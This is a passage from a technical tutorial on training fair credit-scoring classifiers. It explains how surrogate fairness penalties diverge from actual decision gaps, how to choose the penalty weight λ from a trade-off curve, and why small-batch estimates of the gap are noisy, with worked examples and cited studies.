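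The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so nobody can count as more than one approval. But an applicant at +1 counts as 0.73 of an approval and one at −1 as 0.27, which hides more than half of the gap between them. Multiplying the distance from the threshold by 5 nearly removes that error, but it also shrinks the gradient for applicants farther from the threshold. The slope falls from 0.20 to 0.03 at a distance of 1, and from 0.045 to about 0.0000015 at a distance of 3. A sharpened penalty therefore acts almost entirely on applicants near the threshold, and it has very little effect if there are few of them.

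### Meeting the penalty without changing decisions

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed that a model can fully satisfy a limit on the surrogate gap and still make highly unfair decisions. On a small artificial dataset, they mapped the decision gap and several surrogates for it across linear classifiers with different slopes and intercepts. None of the surrogates was near zero for the same classifiers as the decision gap.

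The linear surrogate fails partly because it does not depend on the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score. Subtracting 2 from all eight distances in the example gives −1, −1, −1 and −5 for group A, and −3, −3, −3 and +1 for group B. The lender now approves nobody in group A and a quarter of group B. The decision gap has gone from 50 points in favour of A to 25 in favour of B, while the linear gap has stayed at 0.

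Flexible models can also satisfy the penalty without making decisions more equal. Suppose the distances start at +1, +1, +1 and −1 in group A and −1, −1, −1 and +1 in group B, which gives a linear gap of 1. The model can remove this gap by moving group A's one rejected applicant to −3 and group B's one approved applicant to +3. This loses little accuracy because neither decision changes, and the decision gap stays at 50 points. Lohaus and colleagues argue that complex models do this with a few selected records. They trained a kernel classifier (one that scores people by their similarity to training examples) at many settings on 1,000 records from the Adult census data. Tightening the fairness limit affected the decision gap for simpler models, but had no effect when weak regularisation let the model be complex.

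More elaborate surrogates did not solve the problem. One earlier method placed a hinge-type upper bound and a matching lower bound on the decision gap. On the artificial dataset, no model could satisfy both bounds if the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in each direction, even though the actual gap can never exceed 1. Another method's guarantee depended on a condition that users could check only after training, when, as Lohaus and colleagues point out, they could compute the decision gap directly.

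SearchFair uses the surrogate only to steer training and checks the result with the decision gap. It adds λ times a signed surrogate gap to the loss, without squaring it or taking its absolute value, so a larger λ keeps moving the model towards group B even after the surrogate gap has passed zero. With λ at 0 the decisions favour group A, and with λ at 1 they usually favour group B. Under conditions that include a convex training problem, the decision gap changes continuously between these values, so some λ makes it zero. SearchFair finds this λ by repeatedly halving the interval, retraining and measuring the decision gap each time.

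In tests on six datasets, SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero, and only one of the competing trained methods matched it. Linear penalties did reasonably well with simple models on Adult and on Dutch census data, but much worse with complex models. Equal decisions were not always useful. On Adult, every method that achieved parity was close to a model that gives everybody the same answer.

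### The part of the gap that training leaves alone

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, put the problem into one identity. For any applicant, the decision equals the surrogate plus whatever the surrogate gets wrong:

decision = g(t) + [decision − g(t)]

Averaging this within each group and subtracting group B's average from group A's gives:

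decision gap = surrogate gap + remainder

The remainder is the average error of the surrogate in group A minus its average error in group B. With the linear surrogate in the first example, the errors in group A are 0, 0, 0 and 3, which average 0.75. The errors in group B are 1, 1, 1 and −2, which average 0.25. The remainder is therefore 0.5, the whole decision gap. With the plain sigmoid, the surrogate gap is 0.12 and the remainder is 0.38.

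The penalty acts only on the surrogate gap. The remainder is zero if the average error is the same in both groups, but the penalty does not enforce this.

Applicants far from the threshold, which Yao and colleagues call large-margin points, can make the remainder very large when the surrogate is unbounded. An applicant at +10 is one approval but contributes 10 to the linear surrogate, an error of −9. The hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates can also produce large errors above the threshold. In logistic regression models, Yao and colleagues classed 7.6% of the points in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS as large-margin, against 0.8% in a bank's marketing data. Nearly all of them were on the approval side, where these surrogates grow without limit.

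With a sigmoid the pattern reverses, as the error is largest at the threshold, where it is 0.5, and shrinks with distance. If g(t) is within γ of the actual decision for every applicant, each group's average error is at most γ, so the decision gap is at most the surrogate gap plus 2γ. Yao and colleagues state a tighter limit, half the surrogate gap plus γ, but it does not hold for a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. If a model gives everyone in group A a sigmoid value of 0.8 and everyone in group B 0.2, the surrogate gap is 0.6 and γ is 0.2. Their limit is then 0.5, but the lender approves all of A and none of B, so the decision gap is 1. Their proof treats the curve as 0 at the threshold, but a sigmoid is 0.5 there.

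A few applicants near the threshold can add only a little to the remainder. Each of the lender's 300 applicants in group B can add at most 0.5/300, so 30 of them right at the threshold could create a decision gap of up to 5 percentage points that the penalty doesn't measure.

### How much better surrogates help

Yao and colleagues propose the sharpened sigmoid g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wt)), where w is an adjustable steepness. They tried w = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and kept the value that gave the fairest decisions on validation data. The table gives test accuracy and the remaining decision gap, both in percent, for linear classifiers trained with each surrogate.

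| Surrogate | Adult, by sex | Bank marketing, by age | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.8 / 18.2 | 91.0 / 19.2 | 66.6 / 28.1 |
| Linear | 81.0 / 6.0 | 89.2 / 3.7 | 63.6 / 3.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 80.8 / 5.2 | 89.4 / 4.3 | 62.9 / 3.9 |
| Hinge | 80.8 / 5.1 | 89.1 / 3.5 | 62.5 / 3.3 |
| Sigmoid | 80.2 / 3.3 | 88.9 / 2.1 | 62.9 / 3.4 |
| Sharpened sigmoid | 80.5 / 2.9 | 88.9 / 1.4 | 62.7 / 3.0 |

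The sharpened sigmoid leaves the smallest gap on all three datasets, but only the Adult result is convincing. There its gap is 3.1 points smaller than the linear surrogate's, which is large relative to their standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.0 points. On the bank data the standard deviations are 3 to 4 points, larger than any difference between surrogates. Most of the improvement on Adult comes from using a bounded curve, since the plain sigmoid already reduces the gap to 3.3 points. The test may understate the difference for neural networks because it uses linear classifiers, for which Lohaus and colleagues found that linear penalties work best.

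The other remedy, the balanced surrogate, keeps the original curve but multiplies group B's average by a factor b, chosen to make the surrogate gap equal the decision gap:

b = (mean of g in A − decision gap) / mean of g in B

For the plain sigmoid in the example, b is (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.44, or about 0.14. The program retrains with this factor and recalculates it, repeating until the factor settles. Balancing reduced the gap for the three unbounded surrogates in every case but one, where it made no difference. On Adult, the linear surrogate's gap fell from 6.0 to 5.3 points. Balancing sometimes widened the gap for the bounded surrogates, as on Adult, where the sharpened sigmoid's gap rose from 2.9 to 3.7 points. The factor corrects the penalty's value for the current model, but it also changes the gradient. With b at 0.14, the penalty pushes group B's scores up much less than it pushes group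 A's down.

The right steepness for the curve depends on the units of t. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) used a surrogate to require that one group's selection rate be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. The actual decisions fell far short of that fraction with a plain sigmoid, but nearly met it when the distance was multiplied by 50.

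This is probably because their models output probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, all distances from the threshold then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where a plain sigmoid only rises from 0.38 to 0.62. A model that gave everyone in group A a probability of 1 and everyone in group B a probability of 0 would appear to have selection rates in a ratio of 0.61. Khatti and colleagues report that the steeper curve did not make training harder. But they used a specialised optimiser that, in these experiments, computed each gradient from the full training set, so a lender who trains on small batches may not get the same result.

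### Penalties that overwhelm the prediction loss

A signed penalty, like the one in SearchFair, can also fall without limit if its surrogate is unbounded, and training may keep lowering it while everything else gets worse. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, demonstrate this with a single outlier. On artificial data, a linear penalty reduced the decision gap from 0.33 to 0.03 at an accuracy of 0.74. After they added one extreme point from the disadvantaged group, which the unpenalised model already classified correctly, accuracy had to fall to 0.53 for the linear penalty to reach the same gap.

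They also prove when the loss has no minimum at all. Take a yes/no feature that is more common in group A. Making its weight ever more negative raises the prediction loss roughly in proportion, because some people with the feature have a positive label, and lowers a linear penalty in proportion. Above a critical λ the penalty wins:

critical λ = share of all records with the feature and a positive label / (share of A with the feature − share of B with it)

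In Adult, the feature for working in protective services gives a critical λ of only about 0.066. Accuracy barely falls, because 4% of the records have that feature, but the prediction loss becomes huge. A squared or absolute gap cannot decrease without limit, since it is never negative.

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three surrogates that are more stable. Their log-sigmoid difference uses a different curve for each label, chosen so that the penalty merges with cross-entropy and simply reweights the training records. If the lender's decisions favour group A and λ is 0.1, the weights are:

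| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 − 0.1/0.7 = 0.86 | 1 + 0.1/0.7 = 1.14 |
| Group B | 1 + 0.1/0.3 = 1.33 | 1 − 0.1/0.3 = 0.67 |

Training gives more weight to group B's repayments and group A's defaults. As long as λ is no larger than the smaller group's share, here 0.3, no weight is negative, so the loss cannot decrease without limit.

The log-sigmoid sum rewrites the decision gap as the share of A approved plus the share of B refused, minus 1. It then replaces the step function in each share with a log-sigmoid scaled to lie always above it, so the penalty is never smaller than group A's lead in approvals. But the bound is loose. In the eight-person example, the penalty is 1.88 for a gap of 0.50, and it is at least 1 even for a model that gives both groups identical scores. To bring the penalty down to 0.05, a lender would therefore have to favour group B heavily.

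The third, the plain sigmoid, is bounded but harder to optimise, particularly in deep networks, because its gradient approaches zero far from the threshold.

Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a neural network on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to detect smiling with parity between the sexes. The linear penalty failed almost at once, with an average log-likelihood 1,000 times worse than that of the other penalties. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were less affected. The log-sigmoid difference performed very well despite having the weakest guarantees. The log-sigmoid sum fitted the labels less well, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the larger datasets. The log-sigmoid difference therefore looks like a sensible first choice for a deep network, provided the lender tracks the decision gap.

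They also question SearchFair's premise. With some surrogates, no λ makes the decisions favour the other group, so there is no crossing point to find. With neural networks, the decision gap may jump as λ changes.

### A poor gauge can still give good decisions

Linear penalties still have some support in the most recent theory. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which minimising the smooth loss leads to the same approvals as minimising a weighted sum of actual errors and the actual decision gap. These conditions concern only the slopes of the functions at the threshold. In the fairness-specific condition, the difference in the prediction loss's slope between positive and negative labels must equal the difference in the fairness surrogate's slope between the two groups. Otherwise, λ would weight fairness differently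 in the smooth loss and in the decisions.

Cross-entropy with a signed covariance penalty meets these conditions. Setting the derivative of that loss to zero shows what it does to each applicant:

trained probability = chance of repaying − λ × (chance of being in group A − A's share)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and, among people with the same features as an applicant, 55% would repay and 90% are in group A, which makes up 70% of all applicants. The trained probability is 0.55 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.45, so the lender refuses the applicant. The lender would also refuse if it minimised actual errors plus the weighted gap in decisions between the groups.

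This result does not contradict Lohaus and colleagues, because it assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any set of features, and it covers only a limited range of λ. For an applicant with a 5% chance of repaying and the same features, the formula gives −0.05, which is not a probability, and the loss has no minimum. Most importantly, the decisions are the best ones for a given λ but may still be unequal, so the lender would have to find the right λ by watching the decision gap. A squared covariance penalty does not allow even that, because its gradient shrinks as the covariance approaches zero, regardless of the decision gap.

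Guarantees about surrogates are easy to misread as guarantees about decisions. *FairSplit* (2026), for example, presents a method that separates sensitive information from the rest of a model's internal representation. It proves a bound on a continuous version of the parity gap, but its experiments measure the gap in predicted classes. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the experimental results, though the experiments may well be sound.

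### Plotting the penalty beside the decision gap

To measure the decision gap, the lender can score a fixed set of applicants after each pass through the training data, apply the threshold it will use in practice and subtract one group's selection rate from the other's. It should plot this gap beside the surrogate gap for the same applicants, keeping the sign of both and multiplying neither by λ. The distance between the lines is the remainder. Using held-out applicants also helps to reveal gaps that appear only on new data.

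| Surrogate gap | Decision gap | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Shrinks with it | The surrogate is tracking decisions | Continue |
| Shrinks | Stays open | The remainder is growing | A bounded or steeper curve |
| Stays open | Stays open | λ is too small, or few applicants are where the curve has any slope | A larger λ or a gentler curve |
| Shrinks | Crosses zero and grows | The penalty has overcorrected the decisions | A smaller λ or a steeper curve |

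A steeper sigmoid can stall training, so one option is to start with a shallow one and steepen it as training proceeds. Raising λ is not a reliable fix either. Khatti and colleagues found that, on law school data, strengthening the penalty did not always reduce unfairness.

The plot should include both selection rates, because a model that rejects everyone also has a decision gap of zero. With 300 applicants in group B, one changed decision moves that group's rate by a third of a percentage point, so small steps in the line mean little.

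Both the surrogate and the plot have to use the threshold applied in real decisions. In logistic regression, a lender with a cut-off of 0.6 can centre the surrogate there by subtracting 0.41, the log-odds of 0.6, from each raw score. Parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at others (*Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs*, 2025), so a lender with separate cut-offs for car loans and mortgages, for example, needs a line on the plot for each. Parity can also be enforced at specific thresholds. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained regression model so that the groups match at a chosen list of thresholds, and leaves the rest of the score distribution free.

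## Setting the weight between accuracy and parity

After choosing a penalty that tracks its decisions, the lender still has to choose the penalty weight λ. No single value works everywhere, because λ = 0.1 can close a gap completely in one setup and leave about two thirds of it in another. A case simple enough to solve by hand shows what the right value depends on.

### What λ does in the simplest case

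Suppose the lender's model gives average scores of 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B, so the score gap Δ is 0.20. Group A makes up a share p = 0.7 of applicants. The prediction loss is the average squared difference between score and outcome. The starting scores are the best available, so their errors average zero within each group. Moving every score in a group by a constant c therefore raises that group's average squared error by c².

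To close the gap by an amount t, the model lowers group A's scores by a and raises group B's by b, where a + b = t:

extra error = p·a² + (1 − p)·b²

This is smallest when a = (1 − p)t and b = pt, so the smaller group's scores move further. Substituting these values gives:

extra error = p(1 − p)t²

Closing the whole gap brings both averages to 0.44 and raises the prediction loss by 0.21 × 0.04 = 0.0084. Closing half the gap raises it by a quarter as much.

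With a squared penalty, training minimises p(1 − p)t² + λ(Δ − t)². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

remaining gap, squared penalty = Δ × p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + λ)

No finite λ makes this zero. With an absolute penalty, the quantity to minimise is p(1 − p)t² + λ(Δ − t). Closing the gap a little further always saves λ per unit, while the cost in error rises at the rate 2p(1 − p)t. Training stops where the two rates are equal, or at parity if it gets there first:

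remaining gap, absolute penalty = Δ − λ / (2p(1 − p)), or zero once λ ≥ 2p(1 − p)Δ

| λ | Gap left by squared penalty | Gap left by absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.081 |
| 0.084 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0 |

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove a matching result for parity of the whole score distribution. They measure unfairness by the squared Wasserstein distance from each group's distribution to a common centre. If a predictor may keep a fraction α of the original unfairness, the best one is a blend:

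best prediction = √α × original prediction + (1 − √α) × fully fair prediction

Its extra error is (1 − √α)² times the extra error at full parity, so halving the unfairness adds only about 8.5% of that error. This is consistent with the quarter in the lender's case, because unfairness here is a squared distance, and halving it shrinks the distance itself by only 29%.

With the blend, a lender that already has a plain model and a fully fair one can average their predictions instead of training again. Both results assume that the model can treat the groups separately. A model that doesn't receive the sensitive attribute loses at least as much accuracy for the same reduction in the parity gap, and often more.

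### Why a value of λ does not transfer

If group B made up 1% of applicants instead of 30%, p(1 − p) would fall from 0.21 to 0.0099. The absolute penalty would then close the same gap at λ = 0.004, about 1/21 of the lender's value. A small weight is enough because changing predictions for a tiny group adds little to the overall error.

With a squared covariance penalty, the pattern reverses, because covariance is p(1 − p) times the score gap. The remaining gap is Δ / (1 + λp(1 − p)), so λ = 10 leaves 0.065 at the lender's group shares but 0.182 with the 1% minority. With the absolute covariance, p(1 − p) cancels out and the gap closes at λ = 2Δ, here 0.4, whatever the shares. That weight is therefore easier to reuse across portfolios, although it still depends on the starting gap and the prediction loss.

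The effect of a given λ depends on the prediction loss. Shifting a prediction by a small amount c from the best probability q raises cross-entropy by about c² / (2q(1 − q)). That is 2c² for an outcome with a 50% chance and 10.5c² for one with a 5% chance, while squared error rises by c² in both cases. A λ tuned on squared error therefore closes less of the gap under cross-entropy, especially when the outcome is rare.

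The effect of a given λ also depends on the scaling of the two terms. If a program sums the prediction loss over 256 records but averages within the penalty, λ is in effect 256 times smaller than if it averaged both. Some papers multiply the prediction loss by 1 − λ, so their λ = 0.3 corresponds to 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 in the formula used here.

The best fair predictor can depend on the loss. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the most accurate predictor whose distribution is the same in both groups in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*. Suppose an insurer's 80th-percentile prediction is 700 in a group with 70% of customers and 500 in the other. Under squared error, everyone at the 80th percentile of either group should get the weighted average, 640. Cross-entropy leads to the same averaging rule for probabilities. Under absolute error, the best value is a median, which lies close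 to the larger group's 700 if outcomes vary little around their predictions.

### When a penalty changes a yes/no decision

The derivation above concerns scores, which move smoothly with λ. An individual decision either changes or stays the same. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the best decisions when the lender minimises its error rate plus λ times the signed decision gap. If group A has the higher selection rate at first, the lender should approve applicants whose chance of repaying is above these thresholds:

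threshold for A = 1/2 + λ / (2 × A's share)

threshold for B = 1/2 − λ / (2 × B's share)

At λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.57 for group A and 0.33 for group B. The lender changes its decision only for applicants whose chances lie between the old and new thresholds for their group, so the effect of λ depends on how many applicants fall in that range. At λ = 0.7, group A's threshold reaches 1 and group B's is below 0, so the lender refuses all of A and approves all of B. Sharma and colleagues prove that the lender can find every useful compromise between accuracy and parity without raising λ above the larger group's share, which limits the range it has to search. This result holds only for this loss and penalty.

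When the penalty is an absolute gap, the best decision for one applicant depends on the decisions for everyone else. Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, asks when adding a penalty changes the best decisions. Property elicitation studies which prediction or decision minimises a given loss when the probabilities are known. For instance, predicting the expected value minimises squared error, and picking the more likely outcome minimises the error rate.

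Finocchiaro's theorem covers penalties that depend on the decisions. Under mild conditions, adding such a penalty to the loss leaves the best decisions unchanged for every possible set of probabilities only if minimising the penalty alone would give those same decisions. A parity penalty fails this test, because approving everyone or refusing everyone brings it to zero whatever the applicants' chances are.

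Take one applicant from each group and this objective:

(1 − λ) × average chance of error + λ × |first decision − second decision|

where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse. At λ = 0.15, its values for two pairs of repayment chances are:

| Decisions | Chances 0.8 and 0.4 | Chances 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 0.340 | 0.510 |
| Approve only the first | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Approve only the second | 0.745 | 0.745 |
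| Refuse both | 0.510 | 0.340 |

Without the penalty, the lender would approve only the first applicant in each pair. With it, the lender approves both applicants in one pair and refuses both in the other. It would still treat the two applicants in a pair differently if the first's chance were at least 1/2 + λ/(1 − λ) and the second's at most 1/2 − λ/(1 − λ) (0.68 and 0.32 at λ = 0.15). These limits reach 1 and 0 at λ = 1/3, so from that weight upwards the lender treats both applicants the same unless both outcomes are certain.

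Some other fairness penalties pass the test. One is the sum of each group's average error, which is lowest when every person gets the most accurate decision. Such a penalty can still help when a model is too simple to make the best decision for everyone, because it changes which mistakes the model makes.

Finocchiaro also trained 30 linear models per setting on real data. In German lending records, 72.8% of applicants aged 25 or over had a positive label, against 57.8% of younger ones, and changing λ made little difference. In heart disease records, where the shares were 75% for one sex and 44.9% for the other, parity improved at larger weights, but accuracy tended to fall once λ exceeded 0.3. She attributes the difference to where the group averages fall. Both age groups average above one half, so their average members would get a positive prediction anyway, while the averages for the two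 sexes fall on opposite sides of one half. This is a rough guide, because a model decides about individuals, and a group whose average is far from the threshold can still include many people near it.

### The least that parity can cost

A lower limit on the errors follows from the labels alone. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under exact parity:

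error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference between the base rates

If 50% of group A would repay and the lender approves 44%, it must have wrongly refused at least 6% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Parity gives both groups the same selection rate, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

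For base rates of 50% and 30%, the sum is at least 20 percentage points. With perfect knowledge of who will repay, the lender can reach that limit in several ways:

| Selection rate in both groups | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Wrong decisions among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 60 |
| 44% | 6% | 14% | 84 |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 140 |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. This minimum doesn't depend on group size, so overall accuracy can be high even when a small group has many errors. If group B made up 1% of applicants, a 20% error rate in that group would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

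The same argument covers partial parity. If a decision gap of 5 points remains, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 15 points. But the theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the error rates, not for the increase that parity causes. A model that errs on 15% of each group already has a sum of 30 points, so the theorem doesn't imply that parity would make it less accurate. To find out how much accuracy a real model loses to parity, the lender has to train it at different weights.

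### Sweeping λ and choosing a point

In a sweep, the lender trains the same model at many values of λ and plots each result's accuracy against its decision gap, both measured on validation data (records kept out of training). The trade-off curve shows the highest accuracy found at each size of gap.

Useful weights can differ by a factor of a thousand, so each value tried should be a constant multiple of the one before. Pfohl and colleagues used ten weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10, and kept the other settings that had worked best without a penalty. By the derivation above, an absolute penalty closes the lender's gap at a weight of 0.084, so the five largest of these weights would all produce the same model. It would be better to start with a coarse grid and add values where the gap is changing.

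If training finds the exact minimum, a larger λ can never increase the penalty. Let one model minimise the total loss at λ₁ and another at a larger λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight, and adding those two inequalities gives:

(λ₂ − λ₁) × (penalty at λ₂ − penalty at λ₁) ≤ 0

The first factor is positive, so the penalty cannot rise. *OmniFair* (2021) proves a similar property for its own method and uses it to search for the weight instead of trying a preset grid of weights. The search trains at λ = 0, finds a weight large enough to bracket the target, then narrows the interval.

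The guarantee covers only the penalty itself, on the training data, at an exact minimum. Deep networks rarely reach one, and the lender cares about decisions on new applicants. In the experiments on Adult in *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, larger weights improved fairness in most cases but not all. One penalty tested by Pfohl and colleagues was meant to equalise predictions between the sexes among patients who returned to hospital within 30 days, but it increased the difference from 0.0056 with no penalty to 0.0069 at λ = 10.

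Results also vary with the seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training records. The lender should train models with several seeds at each λ and plot the average and spread of their results. Plotting only the best result at each λ would make the curve look better than the lender could expect from new seeds. Pfohl and colleagues average ten models per weight, though their models differ in training data.

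Suppose the lender's sweep gives these averages:

| λ | Accuracy | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20 points |
| 0.03 | 79.6% | 13 points |
| 0.1 | 78.9% | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 8 points |
| 1 | 76.3% | 3 points |
| 3 | 70.0% | 1 point |
| 10 | 56.0% | 0 points |

The model at λ = 0.3 is less accurate and further from parity than the one at 0.1, so the lender can discard it. *FairPOT* (2025), which adjusts scores after training, reports that some of its weights produce scores that are both less accurate and less fair than the unadjusted ones.

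*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) selects the fairest model that keeps at least 95% of the plain model's accuracy. Here, that floor is 76.0%, and the rule gives λ = 1 when fairness is measured by demographic parity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) allows a larger drop of 10% when it assembles candidate models from datasets that include credit and mortgage records. It obtains 250 to 464 models per dataset and notes that models of similar accuracy often differ considerably in fairness.

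A floor set as a percentage of the plain model's accuracy is simple, but it ignores how accurate a constant prediction would be. On Adult, predicting "low income" for everyone is about 76% accurate and a good model is about 85% accurate, so a floor at 95% of the good model's accuracy allows a loss of nearly half of what the model adds. If only 10% of labels are positive and the plain model is 92% accurate, the same rule sets the floor at 87.4%. A model that predicts negative for everyone is then 90% accurate and has no parity gap, so the rule would select it. A safer rule would require the model to keep, say, 80% of the plain model's advantage over the best constant prediction.

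The rule also doesn't account for how steep the curve is. In the lender's table, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 closes 13 points of the gap and loses 1.1 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 closes 4 more points and loses another 2.6. A lender could reasonably stop at 0.1. People have to decide whether the last 4 points are worth the lost accuracy, and they should settle the rule before they see the results.

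The lender may also want to know whether a better curve is possible. Sharma and colleagues estimate the best curve any model could achieve, using only each person's group and probability of a positive label. They compared it with the curves of four methods, including the fairret penalty library described earlier, on artificial data, images and Adult, averaging over five runs. The estimated curve had lower error than three of the four, and the exception was a method that computes a different, looser limit. On Adult, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the estimate there is only as reliable as that model. The estimate also assumes a separate threshold for each group, which a model without the sensitive attribute can't apply.

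### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Even a very fine sweep can skip good models. Suppose three are available:

| Model | Error | Gap | Error + 0.4 × gap | Error + 2 × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Y | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.176 |
| Z | 0.18 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

Y is a compromise, with a smaller gap than X and less error than Z, but no λ gives it the lowest total if the penalty is the plain gap. X has the lowest total when λ is below 0.4, and Z has the lowest when λ is above 0.4. At 0.4, X and Z tie, and Y's total is higher.

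On a plot of error against gap, points with the same total lie on a straight line, and λ sets its slope. Minimising the total slides this line towards the origin until it touches the last available point. If the trade-off curve is convex (bulging towards the origin everywhere), every point on it is the last for some slope. No λ selects Y, because Y lies in a dent in the curve and the line always reaches X or Z later.

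If the gap jumps suddenly between two neighbouring weights, the curve may have a dent there, although unstable training can also cause a jump. Squaring the gap changes the shape of the curve and can make a missed point reachable. In the table's last column, Y has the lowest total, as it does for any λ between about 1.9 and 2.5. Setting a limit on the gap instead of choosing λ would also find Y, which has the least error of the models allowed under a limit of 0.10.

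Another remedy is to minimise the worse of the two objectives instead of their sum. Each model's score is the larger of its weighted gap and its weighted excess error, which is measured from the lowest error available. If error counts 1.5 times as much as the gap, X scores 0.20, Y 0.09 and Z 0.12, so the method selects Y, which has the lowest score. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a version of this, the weighted Tchebycheff method, to balance two fairness measures because weighted sums miss part of the trade-off curve between them.

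It is less clear how often dents in the trade-off curve matter for parity penalties. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a search method that can reach dents, using the Adult dataset. The two methods produced similar-looking curves, though the search method needed fewer settings to cover its curve. Sharma and colleagues' best possible curve is convex for a very large population, so dents come from limited models, limited data or imperfect training.

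A plot of the frontier can hide this problem. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) draws its frontier as the lower convex hull of its trained models, the tightest convex outline beneath them. With the three models above, that outline would run straight from X to Z and pass below Y. The lender could reach a point between X and Z on that line only by randomly assigning each applicant to one of the two models, so two identical applicants might get different answers.

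### When a large λ goes wrong

If λ is large enough, training can end with a model that gives everyone the same score, because such a model has no gap on any measure of parity. This happens when the model can't shift each group's scores separately. In the simplest case it can, and then even a very large λ only shifts each group's scores, leaving the order of applicants within a group unchanged.

Suppose the lender's model doesn't receive the sensitive attribute and uses only income, which averages 10 units higher in group A. If the score is w × income plus a constant, the gap between the groups' average scores is 10w. Closing it requires setting w to zero, which gives every applicant the same score. With a second feature that averages higher in group B, the model could use one feature to offset the gap from the other and still distinguish between applicants. The risk of collapse therefore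 grows as the useful features become harder to separate from group membership.

*Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (2019) points out that if the sensitive attribute and the label are highly correlated, a classifier can meet parity only by assigning labels at random. This can be true even if the classifier knows the group. To make random assignment possible, the paper gave the model a random number as an extra input. The model relied on that input more heavily as the data was made harder.

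The lender can recognise a collapse by scores that bunch together and selection rates that go to 0% or 100% in both groups. In the lender's sweep, accuracy at λ = 10 is exactly 56%, the same as refusing everyone when 44% would repay. Cross-entropy approaches 0.686, its value when every applicant gets a score of 0.44. Ranking also gets worse. Pfohl and colleagues measured ranking by the chance that a patient who had the outcome scores above one who did not, which is 0.5 for a constant model. In one sweep with age groups, a penalty of λ = 10 cut the parity violation from 0.041 to 0.001 but made ranking much worse in every group.

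A large weight can also do harm without a collapse, because training can lower the penalty without making the decisions more equal. In *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021) measured fairness with a bias parity score, which divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's and multiplies by 100, so 100 means equality. The penalty was 1 minus a smooth version of the ratio, computed from predicted probabilities. They trained neural networks on 156,702 records of people released from prison in Florida, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaging ten runs at each weight.

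When the penalty targeted false positive rates, fairness improved quickly up to a weight of 0.2. Beyond that, the penalty kept falling, but the gap between the actual false positive rates widened again. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch already seen with surrogates, in which a change in probabilities can lower the penalty without making the decisions more equal. Choosing λ by the lowest penalty would have led to the largest weight in the sweep, although the best was near 0.2.

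They tried two remedies. The first, passing the probabilities through a sigmoid, kept the penalty closer to the decisions, but accuracy fell further and training became unstable. Their sigmoid had no multiplier to steepen it, so this result is weak evidence about steep sigmoids. The second was to raise the penalty to a higher power, which weakens its effect near parity, as squaring does in the simplest case. The penalty then tracked the decisions for much longer, although the weight had to be larger. The third power worked best on the Florida data, and the fourth did not reach the best fairness.

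On the Adult dataset, with selection rates as the target, the fourth power did best. At a weight of 0.8, women's selection rate rose from 34% of men's to 99%, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.3%.

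## Estimating the penalty from small batches and testing it on new data

Each training step uses a small random batch of applicants, so the penalty at that step is a noisy estimate of the gap in the full training data. The training data are also only a sample of the people who will apply, so a model trained until it has no gap on those data can still have one among new applicants.

### How noisy one batch is

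Suppose a model approves exactly half of each group, so the true decision gap is zero. A batch of 32 applicants holds 10 people from group B and 22 from group A. The selection rates in the batch differ by chance:

variance of the batch gap = 0.25/10 + 0.25/22 = 0.036

The standard deviation of the measured gap is 0.19, and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.15. A model with no true gap between groups therefore shows a gap of about 15 percentage points in a typical batch.

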